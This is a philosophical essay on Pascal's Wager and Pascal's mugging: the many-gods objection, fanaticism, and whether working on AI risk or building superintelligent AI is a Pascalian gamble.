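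Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, though, can ignore remote possibilities because they are improbable and the stakes are modest. Invented gods are improbable too, but their rewards and punishments can be as great as any other god's. Jackson and Rogers also included Atheism+ in the table because it is logically possible, and Cargile's gods are logically possible too.

Jackson and Rogers would have a better reply if they limited yearly payoffs. If nobody can gain or lose more than 20 units a year, omitting a hypothesis changes the yearly gap between two options by at most 40 times its credence. Islam leads its nearest rivals by 0.3 units a year, so Peter can ignore any number of invented gods if his credences in them add up to less than 0.0075. Some of these gods would also cancel out, since a god who rewards people for thinking about the number seven is no more likely than one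 who punishes them for it.

Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, criticizes several other ways of shortening the list. Some defenders of the wager consider only "genuine options", but Saka complains that they never define the term clearly. If it excludes whatever strikes a person as bizarre or untraditional, he finds the restriction hard to distinguish from emotional prejudice. Others eliminate improbable religions based on evidence, then choose among the rest by expected value. Saka asks why anyone should discard a possibility for being improbable when so much is at stake. Jackson and Rogers's method largely escapes this criticism because it gives improbable religions a small weight instead of none, but their reply about omitted gods does not escape it.

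Jeff Jordan, a prominent defender of the wager, prefers to rely on tradition. He argues that generations of believers have scrutinized the living religions, while nobody has done the same for the invented ones. Pasternack answers that people also traditionally blamed disease on demons for centuries, and that an appeal to tradition will not persuade the unbelievers Pascal hoped to reach. He looks instead to decision theory for limits on which gods to consider. A trickster god like Loki, who rewards and punishes on a whim, has no stable payoffs to enter in a table, so Pasternack leaves him out. This seems harmless, because a god who ignores what people choose gives them no reason to choose one thing over another. But the rule does not exclude another of Pasternack's examples, a god who insists on purple slippers indoors. Pasternack intends the rule as the first of several that together will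 weaken the objection.

Samuel Lebens defends ignoring some religions on grounds of loyalty. He imagines a Jewish Pascal, "Baruch Pascalberg", addressing secular Jews so rooted in their community that they find joining another religion unthinkable. Lebens argues that such people may be blameless, or even praiseworthy, if they consider only Judaism in the wager. He suggests they may owe this to ancestors who made great sacrifices for a Jewish identity, unless the evidence for another religion is overwhelming. A Muslim Pascal could make the same case to Muslims. Ariel Meirav objected that the ancestors sacrificed for the truth about God, so someone who comes to see that truth differently may honour them best by leaving. Lebens also addresses a different question from Jackson and Rogers. Loyalty may excuse people for not considering a rival religion, but it doesn't affect what will happen to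 them if that religion is true.

### Whether people have the credences they need

Even with a settled list, Peter needs credences that he can compare. Duncan accepts that probability matters when the stakes are infinite, so the mere possibility of a god who saves only sceptics does not defeat the wager. On his analysis, Christianity beats unbelief only if a god who saves Christians is more probable than one who saves sceptics. He argues that a responsible person should not judge it more probable, because the wager is meant for people who cannot tell whether God exists, and he thinks they are equally unable to tell what God would require of them.

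The New Testament is an obvious reason to disagree, since no scripture supports the sceptics' god. Duncan replies that the Gospels contain inconsistencies, and that people who were not eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events. These are good reasons to give the testimony less weight, but even weak testimony could make one of two otherwise equally probable gods more probable. Duncan therefore needs a consideration that counts the other way, and he holds that moral considerations matter here as well as scriptural ones.

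A less ambitious version of the worry is harder to answer. Hájek and Jackson note that people often have no exact credence, for instance about whether a neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. If Peter can say only that his credence in Islam is between 0.01 and 0.05, its advantage over atheism is between 0.3 and 1.5. He cannot say whether that advantage is greater than Mormonism's, even if he is sure that Mormonism's is 0.6.

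### Lenny and Irrationalism

Wollen (2022), in *Pascal's Wager: a Reason to Hesitate*, accepts that credences differ among religions but argues that Jackson and Rogers's advice can still be absurd. His character Lenny grew up in a cult called Irrationalism, which blames all suffering on critical thinking. Its god, Lord Dum Dum, condemns any follower who knowingly thinks critically to an eternity in a boiling oven. He also demands that people convert for good reasons, and as soon as they see that they should. Lenny once saw green flames shoot from the god's statue. He suspects a hoax, but has a credence of about 3 per cent in Irrationalism and less in every other religion that offers eternal joy. At college he reads Pascal, finds the argument convincing and converts.

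Unlike followers of other religions, Lenny cannot reconsider his choice, because comparing religions would require critical thinking. The wager seems to require him to be irrational for the rest of his life, and Wollen takes this as a reason to doubt the wager.

One reply is that Lenny should have allowed for the chance of failure, as Jackson and Rogers recommend, since nobody can stop thinking for a lifetime. If Lenny gave his second choice a credence of 1 per cent, it might still be the better bet. Assuming it had the same payoffs and he was sure he could convert to it, Irrationalism would be better only if his chance of succeeding at it were above one in three. Wollen responds by changing the story so that Lord Dum Dum punishes only deliberate and prolonged lapses.

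Another reply is that Lenny undervalued his freedom to change religions. An investor might reasonably refuse a promising stock that locks up the money for twenty years. Wollen answers that Lenny knows so little about other religions, and finds them so improbable, that this freedom is worth little to him.

A referee for the journal objected that 3 per cent is far too high, and gave four reasons:

- Irrationalism seems inconsistent, because it tells people to use reason and then abandon it. Wollen replies that there is nothing inconsistent about driving a car to the scrapyard.
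- It does not explain why there is a universe or why people are conscious. Wollen says that it could have views on such things, and that many ordinary believers could not explain their own religion's answers.
- Its central claim is implausible. Wollen agrees, but notes that somebody had to think hard to invent thumbscrews and the atom bomb.
- Living morally sometimes requires critical thinking. Wollen accepts this as evidence against Irrationalism, but doubts that it makes 3 per cent unreasonable.

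The referee's objection may be stronger than these answers suggest. Each change to the story makes Lenny less like anyone a reader is likely to meet, and makes it harder to tell whether the advice is wrong or his credences are. Wollen's test is to imagine a case in which 3 per cent is clearly justified and ask whether the advice still seems absurd. He thinks it does. But giving up one's reason can make sense even when the stakes are finite, as it might for a captive who could escape lifelong torture only by taking a drug that destroyed his judgement.

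Defenders of the wager could also accept the conclusion about Lenny and treat it as some evidence against their view, outweighed by the other evidence. Wollen regards this as a respectable option. He finds it less plausible to deny that there is any problem, though he admits that the conclusion began to seem slightly less absurd as he wrote. He calls the worry "by no means fatal" and claims only to have given a reason to suspect that the argument contains a faulty step, without having found it.

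## Pascal's mugging and the case for working on AI risk

Wollen used Lenny to suggest that the wager can give absurd advice. Pascal's mugging, a better-known example, raises a similar objection without mentioning religion or infinity. A stranger asks for a small payment and promises a vast reward in return. The stranger is very unlikely to keep the promise, but anyone who maximizes expected value seems obliged to pay.

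Yudkowsky (2007) raised the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* while thinking about how to design an AI. The stranger in his version wants five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that follows a strict form of Occam's razor, giving less credence to hypotheses that need a longer computer program to describe them. Some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. In one notation, 3^^^3 stands for a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high, and the stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. The stakes of a threat can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat, but for such an AI it could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

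### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between an unarmed mugger and Blaise Pascal, who values every extra day of happy life equally. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger first offers him money for the wallet. Pascal gives him one chance in 1,000 of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal replies that he trusts a promise that large much less.

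The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Before naming a reward, he asks how likely it is that he has these powers and would deliver on any promise he might make. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which gives an expected reward of

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days.

Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over. He has doubts about infinite values, but the mugger points out that his offer doesn't involve any. The limit on yearly payoffs that Jackson and Rogers need against super-worldviews would not help him either, because the mugger offers a great many ordinary happy days.

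Jackson and Rogers set out the resulting objection to the wager in three steps:

1. In Pascal's mugging, a person ought not to hand over the wallet.
2. Pascal's mugging is relevantly similar to Pascal's Wager.
3. So in Pascal's Wager, a person ought not to wager.

They direct all their replies at the second step, and they also consider a mugger who offers infinite rewards.

### Less credence for bigger promises

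Jackson and Rogers reply that Pascal's credence should fall in proportion as the promises grow, so that the offer never becomes worth taking. To turn down 1,000 quadrillion days, he needs a credence below one in 1,000 quadrillion. Bostrom's mugger avoids this by asking about all possible promises at once, and Jackson and Rogers answer that the question is evidence of dishonesty. That seems right, but it only lowers Pascal's credence by a fixed amount, and the mugger can make up for that by promising more.

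Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He refuses to give a credence before he hears the promise, since the mugger could always respond with a bigger number. He then sets his credence in a promise of x days at

1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)),

which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day however large x is. The mugger responds by producing a boss. She claims that whenever he would promise x days, 2ˣ other people are silently promising Pascal the same. Added up over all the promises the mugger might make, the expected reward now grows without limit, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for his doubts about the boss. A credence that shrank exponentially would solve the problem, but Pascal's only reason for adopting it is that he wants to keep his wallet.

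A rule that credence must fall as the promised reward grows would also count against religions. Peter has a credence of 0.5 in atheism, which offers 100 years of reward, and 0.1 in Buddhism, which offers 100 trillion. If credence had to fall in proportion to the length of the reward, his credence in Buddhism would have to be five in 10 trillion. No ordinary positive credence would be low enough for a religion that promises an endless heaven.

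Jackson and Rogers note that their reply could also work against a mugger who offers infinite rewards, if people can have infinitesimal credences. But *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* argues that anyone who allows infinite payoffs should also allow infinitesimal credences, and that wagering has an undefined expected value for someone with an infinitesimal credence in God. An unbeliever could therefore use the same reply against the wager.

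Jackson and Rogers need a reason to give a religion's promise more credence than a mugger's promise of the same size. One possible reason is that the mugger chooses his number to outweigh whatever credence Pascal announces, while the major religions taught that heaven is endless long before anyone calculated its expected value. "Forever" is also no more complicated a claim than "for 10,000 years". We would then have to lower our credence in a promise only when someone raises the stakes to win the bet.

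This would help with the preacher who invents a worse hell. Suppose Peter starts with the same credence in the new god as in Islam, 0.03, and divides it by 500 because the new god's penalty, 10,000 units a year, is 500 times Islam's. His credence falls to 0.00006, and following the new god is worth about 0.6 a year more than atheism, compared with 0.9 for Islam.

### Reasonable gambles of the same form

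Jackson and Rogers also deny that accepting an offer of this form is always irrational. Campaigners ask people for time and money to prevent global warming, nuclear war or "runaway artificial superintelligence", and patients with fatal illnesses try risky treatments. If some of these choices are reasonable, some principle must distinguish them from the mugging, and it is not obvious that the wager belongs with the mugging.

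The trouble with these examples is that high stakes need not come with tiny probabilities. A treatment that works for one patient in twenty is very different from a promise with a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being kept. Hájek and Jackson describe a closer case, which they credit to Kaczmarek. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people, and in exchange for your wallet, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, although snow is extremely unlikely. One difference may be that everyone knows how snow could happen.

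Peter's credences in the religions in his table range from 0.01 to 0.1, so his choice looks more like the patient's than the mugging victim's. Someone with a credence of one in 10 quadrillion in every religion is much closer to Bostrom's Pascal, and the original wager was supposed to persuade that person too.

### Infinite stakes in every decision

The last reply is that almost any decision might have infinite consequences. In most religions, it matters how people use their money, so someone who uses it well might enjoy eleven units of pleasure at each moment in heaven instead of ten. The mugger's offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, which add nothing to long-run value per year. Any chance of an endless improvement outweighs them, so Pascal can ignore the offer.

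This does not show that Pascal should keep his wallet, because the endless rewards might favour paying. The Gospel of Luke tells Christians to give to everyone who asks, and Bostrom's mugger says the money will help orphans.

A mugger who promises an endless reward is harder to dismiss. Peter finds Islam far more probable than the mugger's story, but he could give away his wallet and still be a Muslim. He therefore has to compare the mugger's offer with other uses of the same money. If he thinks giving it to the poor is more likely to improve his afterlife, he should do that instead.

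Graham Oppy's example, which Brecka quotes in *Pascal's Wager Makes Being an Atheist Supererogatory*, makes this dominance of infinite stakes look much less attractive. A lottery has 1,000 tickets and an infinite prize, and a person who already holds 900 of them can get one more by betraying all their friends and family. Oppy asks why anyone should be prepared to do it. If the prize is worth 10 units a year forever, Jackson and Rogers's method values 900 tickets at 9 units a year and 901 tickets at 9.01. The extra 0.01 accumulates forever, so its total eventually exceeds any finite harm the betrayal does.

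Jackson and Rogers suggest elsewhere that people can assign a penalty to breaking a moral rule and subtract it, but a penalty applied only once disappears in the limit. They could add that God might punish betrayal endlessly, but then the case for loyalty would depend on theology. Brecka concludes that what decision theory recommends can conflict with what morality requires. Jackson and Rogers could accept this, since they claim only that infinite payoffs give people a decision-theoretic reason.

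Their reply has an awkward consequence for their own example of runaway superintelligence. The deaths of everyone now alive would be a finite loss, and in their framework finite stakes matter only when the infinite ones are tied. The usual reason for working to prevent the catastrophe, that it might save billions of lives, would therefore count only as a tiebreaker. A person would otherwise need a reason connected with the afterlife, and there may be some. Perhaps God rewards those who protect others, or survivors would have longer to find the right religion.

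### Fanaticism

People who don't want to rely on heaven to defeat the mugger could reject fanaticism, the principle he exploits. This is the view that for any sure finite good and any non-zero probability, however small, some larger finite good at that probability is better. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a donor who can save 1,000 people from malaria for certain, or fund research with one chance in 10,000 of saving a much larger number. Fanaticism implies that the research is better if the number is large enough, even if the chance were one in 10 quadrillion. Jackson and Rogers's method has this implication whenever the infinite stakes balance, because it counts every additional year equally.

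The simplest alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025) notes that there has been little discussion of where a principled threshold would lie. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out a problem for any threshold. Pascal might reasonably fear that the mugger is about to knock him out, but the chance of this happening in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. If he ignored each of these chances, he would ignore the whole danger. Hájek and Jackson also report Kosonen's argument that people who discount small probabilities can be led through a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

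Beckstead and Thomas argue that any way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. *Puzzles for Some* quotes a summary of their main example. A person with one year to live can swap it for a ticket that gives a 0.999 chance of ten years and otherwise kills them immediately. Two tickets give a 0.999² chance of 100 years, three give a 0.999³ chance of 1,000 years, and so on. Each additional ticket multiplies the reward by ten and removes only a thousandth of the remaining chance of survival, so each seems worth taking. But a person who took 10,000 tickets would have only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving.

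Someone who accepts every swap, and agrees that the last ticket is therefore better than the original year, has accepted fanaticism. Someone who refuses a swap turns down ten times as much life to avoid a very slight extra risk. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but still prefers the original year to the last ticket, has intransitive preferences.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than the consequences of denying it. Russell thinks the situation is unstable, since some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. Jackson and Rogers could therefore have replied that the first step of the mugging argument, that Pascal ought not to pay, is less certain than it seems.

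### Many muggers

Hájek and Jackson point out that the problem arises even if the mugger says nothing. Any stranger in a crowd might secretly have magical powers and reward a gift, so someone who pays Bostrom's mugger should apparently keep giving wallets away. But a stranger might also punish the gift, and it is hard to say how the calculation comes out.

Hiller and Hasan use this kind of symmetry to argue that Pascal can refuse without abandoning expected value reasoning or rounding small probabilities down to zero. Someone else in the alley might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the mugger down. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to what he might gain by paying and away from what he might gain by refusing.

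They compare this to the many-gods objection, in which rival gods offset one another. Jackson and Rogers answer that objection by appealing to differences in credence, and the mugger could try the same. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, paying is worth more than the wallet if it raises Pascal's chance of the reward by more than one in 1,000 quadrillion, so the possibilities must balance almost perfectly to offset one another. Yudkowsky had already worried that such tiny differences would dominate his AI's decisions.

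Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's word does not support his claim. Someone with the powers he describes would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that he lacks them. They concede that Pascal should perhaps pay if the possibilities did not balance out.

This may help Jackson and Rogers more than their own replies do, because it gives them a principled way to distinguish the mugging from the wager. Peter can weigh scriptures, testimony and arguments for and against each religion, but he has nothing comparable for choosing between the mugger and an imaginary rival. Anyone who thinks, like Duncan, that a responsible person should not find one saving god more probable than another cannot draw this distinction.

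### Whether work on AI risk is a mugging

When people compare work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging, they may be thinking of either the probability that AI causes a catastrophe or the probability that a particular project or donor prevents one.

Prominent estimates of the danger itself are far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent. In November 2026 Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such estimates are reliable enough to guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events to base them on. The lack of a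 record is a good reason to distrust a figure like 25 per cent, but it is no evidence that the chance is as low as one in 10 quadrillion.

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky objected to dismissing a gamble as Pascalian just because the payoff is large. A large payoff does not make the probability small or mean that other possibilities will cancel the payoff. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* attributes the wager's flaws to rival religions and to people's poor reasoning about infinities and very small probabilities. Neither flaw depends on the stakes being high.

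The effect of one project or donor is much less certain. The table gives some illustrative figures for a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

| | Reduction in risk | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful project | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| A tiny contribution | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 8 billion | 0.000008 |
| The same contribution, counting future people | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 8 billion billion | 8,000 |

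The first row does not require an extreme view of the danger. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and a project removes one part in 100,000 of that risk, the reduction is one in a million. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the same project saves 80 lives in expectation, which could still justify a modest budget. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal’s mugging* compares such work to voting, where each person also has a small chance of deciding the result.

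The comparison with a mugging is much fairer in the last row, where the contribution matters only because of the vast number of people who might exist in the future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes such a mugging. The mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to realistic credences about how everyday acts might affect humanity's long-term future. As Hiller and Hasan read him, Balfour argues that someone who maximizes expected utility would have to make even the smallest decisions for the sake of that future. Hiller and Hasan disagree, partly because they think at least some of the effects he describes are as likely to be bad as good.

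Sceptics could raise the same doubt about AI safety research, which might help companies build powerful systems sooner. Even a project in the first row is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk on balance. But people can look for evidence of this by checking whether a safety method works or whether companies use it, while Pascal has no similar way to check the mugger's promise.

### An AI wager with infinite stakes

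These figures are all finite, but Leben (2020), in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, considers an argument from infinite loss. Its premise is that a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. If the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI might plausibly cause it, the risks of AI outweigh all its benefits. Pascal's own argument set no threshold of plausibility, but Leben includes one to exclude fears like that of Otto Rossler, a chemist who went to court because he thought CERN's particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

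Hájek and Jackson cite Leben for the conclusion that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but Leben goes on to argue for building AI. Humanity might also die out because it lacked a superintelligent AI that could have saved it from another threat. Leben treats this as an infinite loss too, and says that the two losses cancel. The decision then depends on the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease.

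This cancellation doesn't account for probability, the fault Jackson and Rogers found in the many-gods objection. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent if people build superintelligent AI and 2 per cent if they don't. If extinction is the same infinite loss in both cases, building it is the worse choice by Jackson and Rogers's method, and no finite benefit could make up the difference. If the two figures were reversed, building it would be the better choice even if it did nothing about poverty or disease. Leben also leaves out the option of building it later, which might give people time to reduce the risk from building it without adding much to the risk from not having it.
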